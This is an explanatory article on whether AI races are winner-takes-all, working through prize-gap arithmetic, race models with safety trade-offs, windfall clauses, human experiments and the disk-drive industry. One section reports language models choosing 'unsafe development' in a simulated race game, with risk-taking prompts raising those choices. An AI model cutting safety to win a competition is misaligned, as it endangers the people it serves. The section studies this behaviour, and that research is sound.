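# Does the winner of an AI race take all?

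## What "winner takes all" means in an AI race

In an AI race, companies or states try to build more capable artificial intelligence before their rivals do. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States and DeepSeek in China compete for profit and market share. States, above all the United States and China, compete for military strength, economic power and independence from their rivals' technology.

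In a winner-takes-all race, whoever comes first gets nearly everything and the others get nearly nothing. Many arguments about AI races assume this payoff. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025), a working paper on why competitors fail to hold back collectively, describes the fear that the first to reach advanced capabilities may capture the entire market, while falling behind may permanently displace a firm or leave a nation strategically vulnerable.

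The assumption matters because the size of the reward affects how much a competitor will give up to come first, including safety work. Testing takes time, and safety research uses chips that could run other research. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes how each firm has a reason to cut safety to raise its chance of winning, and how its cuts encourage rivals to do the same. The assumption can have this effect even if it is false. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) warn in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* that people who believe in a race may cut corners on safety whether or not the race is real.

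### The prize gap

In the strict sense, "winner takes all" means that a single competitor gets all or nearly all of the reward. Writers often use the phrase more loosely. *Beyond Monoliths* (2025), a paper on combining many specialized AI models, applies it to markets in which a few dominant companies take most of the profit. The third-placed company in such a market may be very rich, and it loses much less by missing first place than it would if the winner took everything.

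The prize gap, which is the difference between what a competitor gets by winning and by losing, measures how close a race comes to the strict case. Suppose two labs have equal chances of winning, the total reward is 100, and one lab can raise its chance from 50 to 60 percent by hurrying. If the winner gets 100 and the loser 0, hurrying raises that lab's expected reward from 50 to 60, a gain of 10. If the winner gets 60 and the loser 40, it raises the expected reward from 50 to 52, a gain of 2. The larger gap gives the lab five times as much reason to hurry, even though its expected reward at even odds is 50 in both cases.

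In general, with a chance *p* of winning, a reward *W* for the winner and a reward *L* for the loser, the expected reward is

*pW* + (1 − *p*)*L* = *L* + *p*(*W* − *L*).

Each added percentage point of *p* is worth one hundredth of the gap *W* − *L*, whatever their total. Suppose hurrying means skipping a safety test, and the lab estimates the expected loss from skipping it at 5. The lab skips the test under the 100/0 split and runs it under the 60/40 split.

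Money already spent does not change the gap. If each lab has spent 50 on training its model, the 60/40 split leaves the winner with a profit of 10 and the runner-up with a loss of 10, so the gap is still 20. A runner-up can therefore lose money in a market that is far from winner takes all.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calculates how labs might respond to a larger gap between the winner's reward and the losers'. In the model, three labs each keep a basic value if no catastrophe occurs, and the winner also gets a prize. When the prize makes up 25 percent of the total value, the labs put about 8 percent of their computing power into making their AI more capable. At 50 percent they put in half, and at 75 percent they put in 95 percent, the most the model allows. If the total is 100, the winner's reward rises from 50 to 67 to 83 across the three cases,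 and each loser's falls from 25 to 17 to 8. Gan built the scenario for illustration and did not estimate it from the behavior of real labs, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

### An uncertain winner and a small prize

Some races also have a payoff discontinuity, a sudden jump in reward when a competitor moves from just behind to just ahead. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) studies how people and language models play a simplified AI race with such a jump. The player with more progress at the end wins a prize of 100, a tie splits it evenly, and a player who is behind gets none of it. A safe move brings one unit of progress and an unsafe move one and a half, so replacing one safe move with an unsafe one can break a tie and raise a player's prize from 50 to 100. The loser still keeps the smaller payments it collected during the race.

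A small lead seldom decides real competition, since a lab that is a month ahead may still fail to win the customers. Modelers express this with a contest function, a formula that turns a competitor's lead into its probability of winning. In Gan's version, each month of lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by the same factor, and a year's lead multiplies them by about 2.5. A lab one year ahead of two rivals who are tied with each other wins 55 percent of the time, compared with one third when all three are tied.

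People often confuse the claim that nobody knows who will win with the claim that the losers still earn something. Uncertainty smooths the expected payoff, because a small lead only slightly improves the odds of winning, but the prize stays as large as before and somebody still gets nothing. If the losers earn something, the prize itself is smaller.

The table separates the two effects for two labs and a total reward of 100. It shows how much a lab's expected reward rises when the lab moves from one month behind its rival to one month ahead, using Gan's contest function and baseline sensitivity.

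| | Winner 100, loser 0 | Winner 60, loser 40 |
|---|---|---|
| The lab in front is certain to win | 100 | 20 |
| Each month of lead improves the odds by about 8 percent | 3.75 | 0.75 |

With these numbers, uncertainty reduces the value of a small lead more than sharing does. But uncertainty does little to help a lab that is far behind. A lab five years behind can expect about 1 out of 100 under the winner-takes-all split and about 40 under the shared split.

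A fast race is also poor evidence that the winner takes all. In Gan's model, the labs' speed depends on the size of the prize multiplied by how sensitive the contest is to timing. Halving either one cuts research from 50 percent of computing power to about 8 percent. Labs may therefore be hurrying because they believe the prize is enormous, or because they believe a moderate prize reliably goes to whoever is first.

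*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a race between rival countries, with a separate parameter for each claim. The winner receives 1 and the loser receives 1 − *W*, where *W* is now the gap between the two prizes rather than the winner's reward, as it was above. At *W* = 1 the winner takes all, and the 60/40 split corresponds to *W* = 1/3. The other parameter sets how uncertain the outcome is. As it falls to zero, even the smallest advantage in capability becomes enough to guarantee a win, whatever the value of *W*.

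Dasdan draws the same distinction from a real event. In early 2025 DeepSeek released a model that Dasdan says reasoned as well as the leading models and was trained far more efficiently. Dasdan takes this as proof that the leaders cannot rely on money and chips to stay ahead, so who will eventually win is radically uncertain. But Dasdan adds that the episode "does not reduce the 'winner-take-all' prize of the final breakthrough".

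The distinction is sound, but Dasdan asserts the size of the prize without measuring it. Present sales could not settle its size, because the prize belongs to future systems at or beyond human level. Imitation can shrink a prize as well as make its winner harder to predict. If followers can match a breakthrough within months, the leader has only those months to sell something that nobody else offers. Dasdan acknowledges that rivals may copy, steal or independently rediscover AI capabilities, and that the winner-take-all assumption may then prove mistaken.

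### What pushes a market toward one winner

Economies of scale are the most familiar force. Training a leading model costs a great deal before the first sale, and a company with more customers can spread that cost over more sales. Korinek and Vipra (2025), in *Concentrating intelligence*, find fierce competition among the leading developers but think that economies of scale, along with economies of scope (savings from making several products with the same inputs), may concentrate the market later. They also examine the danger of tipping, in which a market slides toward a single supplier once that supplier is far enough ahead.

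A product has network effects when it becomes more useful as more customers join, as a messaging service does. Switching costs are the money and trouble of leaving a supplier, for instance when a business has to retest software that it built around one model.

A supplier may also learn from its users. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, model a company that adapts a developer's AI model for its own customers. As those customers use the product, the company learns to adapt that model more cheaply, which gives it a reason to keep using it. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) theorizes that the industry tends toward competition while models learn mainly from fixed public data. Once data from use and from other models improve quality strongly enough, the industry tends toward natural monopoly, a market that one supplier can serve more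 cheaply than several. The paper argues that the industry crosses this threshold as such data come to dominate training.

### What pushes the other way

Multi-homing means using several competing suppliers at once. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, studied it with data from Microsoft's Azure cloud and from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can use hundreds of models. The share of firms using more than one model rose from about 25 percent in mid-2023 to about 50 percent in mid-2025. But most of those firms gave over 90 percent of their usage to a single model, which looks more like trying out alternatives than dividing the work. Multi-homing of this kind keeps a second supplier available but brings it little revenue.

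Imitation lowers prices. Demirer and colleagues found that open models, which other companies can run and sell access to, cost about 90 percent less than closed models with similar test results. Yet open models stayed below 30 percent of usage, so many customers were paying for something the tests did not measure.

Customers also need different things. Programmers on OpenRouter mostly used models close to the best available, while people doing translation or role-play used much weaker ones, and no model led in every use. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025), an earlier analysis of the same marketplace, reports that developers used Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet more than Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for coding, even though Claude was more expensive and scored lower on a programming test. Claude cost $3 per million tokens (fragments of text) of input, against $1.25 for Gemini, and scored 60.4 percent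 against Gemini's 72.9. Google at first limited how much developers could use Gemini, so the comparison is not quite fair to it.

So far no one company has taken over the market for language models. In a policy brief on AI markets, the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, counted 47 developers of such models in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024. Over three years, the number of developers offering the best performance at some price rose from 2 to 8, and developers typically stayed in that group for only a few months. The OECD still expects the risks to competition to grow, because a few companies control key inputs and many of them also sell the finished services. It also notes that data on market shares are hard to obtain, and the number of developers doesn't show how revenue is divided among them.

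### Measuring who earned what

A company's market share is its portion of the total revenue or total use in a market. The two can differ widely, since a cheap model may get much of the use but little of the revenue. Economists measure how concentrated a market is with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the companies' squared percentage shares. A monopoly has an HHI of 10,000, a market split 60/40 has 5,200, and a market of five equal companies has 2,000.

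The HHI measures concentration at one moment, so it can stay high while the leader keeps changing. Anthropic, Google and xAI each held the largest share on OpenRouter at some point in 2025, according to Demirer and colleagues. The HHI can also be high when every company is losing money.

Revenue is what a company takes in from sales, and profit is what remains after its costs. An AI developer's costs include the chips used to answer customers' requests, research, and training the next model. When running costs, including research, exceed revenue, the difference is an operating loss.

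Young companies often report a run rate instead of a year's revenue. A run rate is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, for example one month's sales times twelve. Suppose a company sells $100 million in January and increases its sales by $100 million every month. Its run rate in December is $14.4 billion, but its revenue for the year is $7.8 billion.

Value created is the whole benefit a technology brings to its users and makers. Value captured is the part a given company keeps as profit or as gains on shares it holds. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) predicts that many suppliers will sell at close to commodity prices and that model developers will capture little value. It compares them with early railroads and utilities, which built costly infrastructure while their customers got most of the benefit. This analogy proves nothing about AI by itself, but it suggests another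 way the prize gap could be small, since the company in second place may earn little and the winner hardly more.

The distinction also applies to countries. The OECD expects that countries without strong AI industries can still become more productive by using AI, but would receive only a limited share of the profits from developing it.

Four questions help place a race between the extremes. When states compete, the stakes are power and security instead of revenue and profit.

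- **How long did the lead last?** The lag is the time between the leader reaching a capability and a follower reaching it. A short lag gives the leader little time to charge for being alone.
- **What did second and later places earn?** Their revenue and profit, set against the leader's, show the size of the prize gap.
- **Did late entrants make a profit?** A company can win many customers after a late start and still spend more than they pay.
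- **Did a small lead matter much?** If competitors a few months apart ended with similar rewards, there was no large payoff discontinuity. If their rewards were far apart, the lead may be the cause, but so may better distribution, lower prices or a product that suited more customers.

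## The 2016 "Racing to the Precipice" model and its successors

Economists studied races for a single prize long before anyone applied the idea to AI. Their standard example was the patent race, in which several firms look for the same invention. The first to find it gets exclusive legal rights, and a firm that finds it even a week later gets nothing.

### Patent races

Glenn Loury's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979) models a race in which each firm decides at the start how much to spend on research. Luck determines when a firm makes the discovery, but spending more brings it sooner on average. No firm can get ahead, because a firm that has searched for a year without success is no closer than it was on the first day. When more firms join, each spends less, but the first discovery tends to come sooner because more firms are looking.

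Drew Fudenberg and colleagues studied firms that can see each other's progress in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983). Suppose two firms each need ten equal steps to reach a patent worth 100, and one has already taken its first step. If they now move at the same speed, the follower comes second and gets nothing. If the follower speeds up, the leader sees it and speeds up too, and still has one fewer step to pay for. The follower can't expect a profit from any plan, so it gives up, and the leader can finish at its own pace.

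This result requires the leader to respond in time. If the follower can jump ahead, perhaps because a discovery lets it skip several steps or because the leader learns of its progress too late, a small lead doesn't decide the race, and both firms keep spending. In *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), by Christopher Harris and John Vickers, each step takes an unpredictable amount of effort. The leader works harder than the follower, and both work harder as the gap closes.

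The same winner-takes-all prize can therefore produce an intense race or almost none, depending on whether the follower still has a chance. AI developers release finished models but keep unfinished ones to themselves, so a follower can hope to overtake before the leader notices. Unlike the winner of a patent race, the first developer of an AI capability gets no exclusive legal right to sell it, so the assumption that the winner takes all needs some other justification.

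### A race in which safety costs speed

Patent-race models leave out the possibility that hurrying causes a disaster. *Racing to the Precipice*, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, builds its model around that possibility. The paper appeared in 2013 as a technical report of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute and in 2016 in the journal *AI & Society*. Many later models of AI races start from this one.

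Each team in the model has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster. The losers' safety levels do not affect the danger, because the losers do not finish building an AI.

A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, where *e* is the "enmity" between teams. Enmity is therefore the difference in payoff between winning and losing when no disaster occurs. At *e* = 0, a team does not care which team succeeds. At *e* = 1, the winner takes all, and a team values a rival's success no more than a disaster.

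Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can win only by choosing a safety level below *s* − Δ, so the most it can expect from winning is just under *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it expects (1 − *e*)*s*. It stays behind as long as

(1 − *e*)*s* ≥ *s* − Δ, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing the race. Armstrong and colleagues find that it therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, or full safety if Δ/*e* is above 1. The table applies this result to a lead of 0.1.

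| Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster | Leader's expected reward | Follower's expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 90% | 0.1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 80% | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 0.25 | 0.4 | 60% | 0.4 | 0.3 |

In the first row, the follower expects to gain nothing whether the leader succeeds or fails, so it has no reason to slow down for safety. The leader can stay ahead only by giving up nearly all its own precautions.

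The winner's reward stays at 1 throughout the table while the loser's rises, so part of the improvement comes from a larger total. But sharing also helps when the total is fixed at 100. Under a 60/40 split, a loser gets two thirds of what a winner gets, so *e* is one third and the leader's safety is 0.3. The leader expects 18 and the follower 12, compared with 10 and 0 under a 100/0 split. The leader gives up 40 percent of the reward but still expects more, because sharing triples its chance of getting any reward. A leader with a lead above 0.6 would lose by sharing, since it would already be fairly safe without it.

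### What the teams know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the average risk when teams know less. They drew each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum. The table uses their formulas for two teams and a maximum of 1. At that maximum, a team that abandons all safety can make up even the largest possible gap in capability.

| Enmity | Teams know no capabilities, not even their own | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everything |
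|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.25 | 0% | 47% | 23% |

Teams that know nothing are the safest. They can't tell whether the race is close, so they have to judge a cut in safety by its average effect. Cutting safety by 0.01 raises a team's chance of winning by one percentage point, which is worth one percent of the difference in value between winning and losing. The cut also raises the chance of disaster by one percentage point in the half of cases where the team wins. At an enmity of 0.5, the gain and the added risk balance only at full safety. But a team that knows it is just behind can be sure that a small cut would put it in front.

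More teams also make a full-information race more dangerous, because the best two are more likely to be close. Going from two teams to five raises the average risk from 67 to 83 percent at an enmity of 1, and from 42 to 67 percent at 0.5. Five teams that share half the benefit are therefore as dangerous as two teams in a winner-takes-all race.

Ignorance of rivals' capabilities may stop being an advantage in a longer race. According to Gan, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), by Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, finds that hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to keep to a slow pace. The firms in that model choose their speed repeatedly, so each has to judge whether the other is still holding back, whereas the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose only once and have no agreement to monitor.

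Enmity is also hard to measure. A company might care little about a rival's success because the rival leaves it some customers, or care a great deal because it distrusts the rival's values. Both considerations affect *e*, so revenue and profit figures could reflect only part of it.

### When a small lead does not guarantee victory

In Armstrong and colleagues' model the highest score always wins. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* drops this rule for its race between two countries. The countries are trying to build artificial superintelligence, an AI far better than people at nearly all economically relevant mental work. If both take the same precautions, the country that is ahead by Δ wins with probability

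*P* = 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/σ)),

where σ stands for uncertainty. As before, a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, against 1 for a safe win.

Leaving disaster aside, the leading country expects *P* + (1 − *P*)(1 − *W*), which equals 1 − *W* + *WP*. A slightly larger lead matters only through its effect on *P*, and *P* rises by *P*(1 − *P*)/σ per unit of lead. The gain from a slightly larger lead is therefore

*W* · *P*(1 − *P*)/σ.

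| | Countries level (Δ = 0) | One country well ahead (Δ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Low uncertainty (σ = 0.1) | 2.5*W* | 0.07*W* |
| High uncertainty (σ = 0.5) | 0.5*W* | 0.39*W* |

The gain is the same for the country behind, which wins more often as the gap narrows. When the countries are level and uncertainty is low, a small lead nearly decides the race, so each has a strong reason to seek one. More uncertainty weakens that reason. When one country is well ahead and uncertainty is low, the outcome is almost settled, so neither gains much from a small change in the gap. More uncertainty can increase that gain by making the outcome less settled. A smaller *W* reduces the gain in every cell.

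In the full model, each country either pauses, which removes the danger from its own project, or races. If a racing country wins, it has a 15 percent chance of losing control of the AI. The harm from losing control, *C*, is on the same scale as the prize, so *C* = 2 means a loss twice as large as the value of a safe win. A disaster in this model can therefore be much worse than losing the race, whereas Armstrong and colleagues set the value of a disaster at 0, the same as losing a winner-takes-all race.

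Depending on the gap between the countries and the size of *C*, the race falls into one of four "worlds":

- **Safe Harmony:** both countries pause, because losing control would cost too much.
- **Preemption:** both race, because each fears the other's victory more than the danger.
- **Trust:** each is willing to pause if the other does, but races if the other races.
- **Subversion:** the country ahead pauses, and the one behind races to catch up.

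For level countries, the paper's formulas give the following values of *C* above which a country prefers to pause.

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| *W* = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| *W* = 1/3 (the 60/40 split), σ = 0.1 | below 0 | 2.3 |
| Winner takes all, σ = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |

In the top row, values of *C* below 1.6 lead to Preemption, values between 1.6 and 8.9 to Trust, and higher values to Safe Harmony. Under the 60/40 split, Preemption disappears. A country would then match a rival's pause even if losing control did it no harm beyond the lost prize. It would still race against a racing rival unless *C* exceeded 2.3, so a smaller prize does not remove the need for trust.

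Less intuitively, greater uncertainty can make a country far behind less willing to race. When the winner takes all, the gap is 0.5 and σ = 0.1, such a country wins 0.7 percent of the time if both pause. Racing raises this to 2.9 percent. Its racing causes harm only if it wins, so racing adds just 0.4 percentage points of disaster risk, and the country keeps racing until *C* exceeds 4.1. At σ = 0.5, racing raises its chance of winning by more, from 27 to 33 percent, but adds 5 percentage points of disaster risk, so it pauses once *C* exceeds about 0.3.

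These numbers depend on the race ending with the first superintelligence. A loser that kept building could cause its own disaster, or catch up and shrink the winner's prize. In the equations, one of the two countries always wins, so σ measures how loosely capability determines the winner, although the paper describes it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible at all.

### How much danger comes from the contest

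Even labs that shared every reward equally would have some reason to go too fast, because each would gain from reaching advanced AI sooner while its rivals bore part of the danger it created. Gan tries to separate this incentive from the incentive to finish first.

The model covers a takeoff period, from AI that can automate the engineering of AI systems to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any of the three labs destroys the value of all three. If none occurs, in the main version the winner ends with four times as much value as each loser, so the race is not strictly winner-takes-all.

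The racing labs put half their computing power into capability research and finish in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If they instead follow a shared rule that maximizes their joint value, they put 0.06 percent of their computing power into capability research, the takeoff lasts 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 6 percent. The labs still finish eventually because their stock of chips doubles every six months.

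Gan describes the difference through the smallest reduction in danger that would persuade a lab to accept one more month of delay. Under the common rule, this threshold is 0.25 percent a month, which reflects only the loss from waiting. For a racing lab, it is 8.3 percent. Waiting again accounts for 0.25 of this, the danger that falls on rivals for 0.5, and the contest for about 7.5. These percentages measure accumulated danger, not percentage points of catastrophe probability.

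How much of the extra risk the contest explains depends on which cause is removed first. If the prize no longer depends on speed, catastrophe risk falls from 75 to 12 percent, which closes 91 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule. But if each lab first takes full account of the danger it creates, risk falls to 33 percent with the contest still in place, and removing the contest then closes the remaining 39 percent of the gap.

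| Catastrophe risk when labs race | Contest removed first | Contest removed second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 percent | 91% of the gap | 39% | 65% |
| 25 percent | 69% of the gap | 20% | 44% |

The order matters because the two causes multiply each other. If a lab counts only a third of the danger it creates, the danger must be three times as large to outweigh any given benefit of speed, including better odds of winning. The averages are the fairer summary, and by that measure the contest explains most of the gap when AI is very dangerous and less than half when it is moderately dangerous.

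These percentages do not measure the size of the real prize. Gan assumes that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, then sets the contest's sensitivity to timing so that the model produces this speed. Only the product of prize and sensitivity affects the speed, so other pairs fit equally well. If the prize is half the total value, a year's lead multiplies a lab's odds of winning by about 2.5. The race is the same if the prize is a quarter and the factor is about 6, or if the prize is three quarters and the factor is about 1.8.

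Research can be fast even without a contest. When the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 percent, the labs' impatience and disregard for danger to others are enough to push research past the assumed 50 percent. The 75 percent figure comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers gave median estimates of 5 to 10 percent, although those surveys did not ask about a full-speed takeoff.

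Gan's model also suggests why a lab would hesitate to slow down alone. If one lab adopts the common rule's pace, its rivals cut research only from 50 to 35 percent, and the industry gets 27 percent of the risk reduction it would get if the rule bound every lab. In September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed. In the model, such an agreement can lower risk by increasing safety work, but it doesn't reduce what each lab gains from speeding up.

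Publishing every discovery instantly would have the same effect as the common rule. No lab could get ahead, so the size of the prize would no longer matter. In practice, labs publish late and leave things out, and what they publish also reaches foreign rivals, whom the model omits.

### Income along the way

In the models described so far, competitors are rewarded only at the end. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) adds income during the race. Two developers compete over many rounds, and in each round they divide a small benefit in proportion to their speed. The first to finish gets a much larger prize, which the two share only if they finish together.

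Safe development costs 1 per round and moves at speed 1. Unsafe development costs nothing and moves at speed 1.5, but a developer that is always unsafe may lose everything it earned. With a benefit of 4 per round, two safe developers each earn 1 after costs, and two unsafe ones each earn 2. If one is safe and the other unsafe, the safe one earns 0.6 and the unsafe one 2.4. The slower developer always keeps some income from each round but gets none of the final prize.

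In a short race, the final prize outweighs everything else. Let *v* be that prize divided by the number of rounds a safe developer needs, and let *p* be the risk of losing everything. Two safe developers earn *v*/2 each per round. Two unsafe ones finish sooner and earn 1.5*v*/2 each per round, which they keep with probability 1 − *p*. Both do better by being safe when *v*/2 is larger than 1.5(1 − *p*)*v*/2, which is true when *p* is above one third.

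Han and colleagues assume that developers tend to copy whoever is doing better, so safety spreads only if safe developers do better on average. An unsafe developer that meets a safe one takes the whole prize, worth 1.5*v* per round. Averaged over both kinds of opponent, safe developers do better only when 1 > 4.5(1 − *p*), which means *p* must be above about 78 percent. When *p* is between 33 and 78 percent, everyone would do better if all were safe, yet unsafe development takes over.

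In a very long race, the income from each round outweighs the final prize. At a 60 percent risk, unsafe developers dominate a short race, while developers who are safe, or who start safe and then copy their opponent, dominate a long one. If the risk is low, developers in a long race can be too cautious, and all of them would be better off taking more chances. Present income can therefore reduce the pressure to hurry, but only if the final prize is far enough away or small enough.

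How safely developers behave also depends on who competes with whom. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) keeps the same rewards but places the developers in networks. This changes little when all developers have the same number of competitors, but when a few have many competitors and most have few, unsafe development becomes rarer under nearly all the conditions tested. A winner-takes-all prize may therefore cause less harm in an industry with a few highly connected companies than in one where all companies have similar positions.

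### Shrinking the prize by agreement

Companies could also agree in advance to share the prize. In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a windfall clause, under which AI developers promise to donate part of any extremely large profits to good causes. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* adds such a promise to Armstrong and colleagues' model.

The winner gives away a share *τ* of its profits. The firms value a donated dollar at 1 − *d*, compared with 1 for a dollar they keep. Winner and loser value the donation equally, so it does not add to the gap between them. It reduces enmity from *e* to

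*e*(1 − *τ*)/(1 − *τd*).

With a lead of 0.1, an enmity of 0.5 and *d* = 0.4, the leader's safety is 0.2 without a clause, and the expected payoffs are 0.2 for the leader and 0.1 for the follower. If the firms pledge half the profits, enmity falls to about 0.31, safety rises to 0.32, and the payoffs rise to 0.26 and 0.18. If they pledge 87 percent, the leader chooses full safety, and the payoffs rise to 0.65 and 0.59. Both firms do better by pledging most of the profits because without the pledge, a disaster would probably leave them with none.

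Firms may also sign before they know who is ahead. In the paper's main example, two firms with an enmity of 0.5 would gain from pledging all their profits if *d* is at most about 0.4. This limit rises as the race becomes more dangerous. A leader that is already safe without the clause gains nothing from it.

The clause takes effect only after every competitor has signed, so no firm risks giving up its profits alone. Making the winner pay is the larger difficulty. The paper notes that a company with such profits might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it. The calculation also assumes that the winner can give away part of the prize, which is easier with money than with military power.

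### How people play the race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. They paired participants recruited online and analyzed the choices of 338 people. Each person played a company and chose safe or unsafe development in every round, with the same payments per round as in Han and colleagues' example.

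The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each one. As described earlier, even the smallest final lead won the whole prize of 100. A winner or tied player could then lose everything earned in the race. The chance of this grew with the share of unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. A player who finished behind did not face this risk.

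The data did not support the researchers' preregistered hypotheses. People in the 60 and 90 percent groups chose unsafe development about equally often, and a separate test of their willingness to take risks did not predict their choices.

The prize rule may help explain why the maximum risk mattered so little. In a race of nine rounds between two players who are always safe, each earns 9 plus half the prize, or 59. A player who instead makes one unsafe choice wins the whole prize and earns 110. Even in the 90 percent group, one unsafe choice out of nine adds only a 10 percent risk, so the expected total is still about 99. If the winner got 60 and the loser 40, the same choice would raise the expected total only from 59 to 63. Fernández Domingos and Han kept the prize rule the same in all groups, so we can't tell from their experiment whether people would play more safely under the smaller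 gap.

The paper's main findings come from analyses the researchers had not planned in advance. The clearest is that players responded to their rivals' choices. When a player was level with a rival and had just chosen safely, an unsafe choice by the rival nearly doubled the odds that the player would choose unsafely next.

The evidence that falling behind drives people to take risks is weaker, despite the paper's title. Among pairs who had both just played safely, a player who was further ahead was less likely to choose unsafely. But this effect was statistically significant only when the analysis accounted for each player's first choice, and then only barely. The rules also made unsafe choices less risky for those behind, since only a winner or a tied player could lose everything. Trailing players may have taken chances out of fear, or because they noticed that the risk was small.

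### How language models play it

*Humans Are More Diverse* had language models play the same game and compared them with the human players. The main comparison used 60 records of play from each of seven models and 340 from people. The prize rule was again the same throughout. Over the first five rounds, people chose unsafe development 56 percent of the time. The rate was 17 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 33 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and 83 percent for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite.

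A model could choose unsafely about as often as people and still behave differently. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano chose unsafely 54 percent of the time, close to the human figure, but no single feature of the race predicted its choices well. For people, the rival's previous move was by far the best predictor. Individual people also varied much more than most of the models did from one race to the next.

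The researchers tested whether Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, could follow the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but correctly worked out the current state of the race only 37 percent of the time and expected payoffs 17 percent of the time. When the researchers showed it the immediate consequences of each choice, its rate of unsafe play rose from 52 to 61 percent. The larger models may understand the game better, but the researchers did not run this test on them.

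In races with three to five players, describing the company's executive in the prompt could reverse a model's response to falling behind. Without a description, GPT-5-nano made unsafe choices 20 percent of the time when leading and 33 percent when last. When the prompt described the executive as very willing to take risks, the rates were 63 percent when leading and 50 percent when last.

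## Disk drives and web search: two earlier technology races

The early leaders in both disk drives and web search later lost their lead. Dozens of firms entered and left the disk drive market over several decades, and three makers remain. In web search, one late entrant ended up with about 90% of the market.

### Disk drives: trailing firms catch up

A hard disk drive stores data on spinning magnetic disks. IBM introduced the first in 1956, and rivals began to follow in the 1960s. The main measure of a drive's quality was areal density, the amount of data that fits on a square inch of disk. Improvements soon appeared in products on sale, so outsiders can work out who was ahead in any year.

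In *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race*, Lerner (1997) examined whether leading or trailing disk drive firms innovated more in the 1970s and 1980s. According to Franco and Filson (2000), in *Knowledge Diffusion through Employee Mobility*, Lerner mostly treated each disk diameter as a separate contest, but also reported some results using a firm's average score across diameters. A firm's score in each diameter is the density of its best drive divided by the highest density on the market. If the firm's best drive stores 15 million bits per square inch and the market's best stores 20 million, the firm scores 0.75 for that diameter.

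Lerner found that disk drive firms behind the leader innovated more than the leader did, even after allowing for technological opportunity, shortage of finance and the turnover of firms. The effect was weaker among firms that made drives for their own computers, and when many firms were entering the industry. In both situations a firm has less reason to watch one particular rival.

In Harris and Vickers's model, described earlier, the leader works hardest. Lerner's result fits a different theory, by the economist Jennifer Reinganum, in which a leader's new product partly replaces sales of its existing one. Suppose the leader earns 60 a year, a follower earns 10, and a better drive would bring either of them 80. Developing it would add 20 to the leader's earnings and 70 to the follower's. *Competition Innovation and the Effect of Knowledge Accumulation* (2023) cites two studies of other industries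 in which challengers put more effort into innovation than firms defending a lead.

Franco and Filson, citing Lerner's work, report that firms close behind the leaders tended to catch up, while firms further behind were more likely to leave the industry.

### Disk drives: who entered and who survived

Much of the upheaval came from smaller disks. The 8-inch drives went into minicomputers, 5.25-inch drives into personal computers and 3.5-inch drives into portable ones. Clayton Christensen's *Rigid Disk Drive Industry* (1993) describes how new companies sold these drives to new kinds of customers, improved them quickly and then took over the established markets. Most of the integrated computer companies that had founded the industry were gone by then.

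Igami, an economist at Yale, estimated from data for 1981 to 1998 that established disk drive makers had a large cost advantage over entrants and strong reasons to move first. They still moved later, and Igami attributed at least 51 percent of the delay to their fear of undercutting their own older products.

Knowledge also spread easily. Patents gave little protection, and California law let employees leave to start competitors. According to Franco and Filson, former employees of existing drive makers founded every firm that was first to sell one of the five major new disk diameters. Being first in a new generation could bring a long lead. Seagate, one of these firms, introduced the 5.25-inch drive, soon became the most prominent independent supplier and still held that position in 1997.

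Of the 68 US firms that entered the disk drive industry between 1976 and 1989, only 19 were still in business at the end of that period. Former employees had started 40 of the 68, including 16 of the 19 survivors. The industry's profits were low while it was expanding and rose only as it matured.

Franco and Filson's estimates for 1977 to 1997 also show how much a technical lead helped a firm survive. A firm whose drives reached three quarters of the best density had an 84 percent chance of surviving to the next year, compared with 75 percent for a firm at one quarter. If those rates held for five years, 42 percent of the first group would remain and 24 percent of the second. A gap of a few percent in density would have changed a firm's chances very little.

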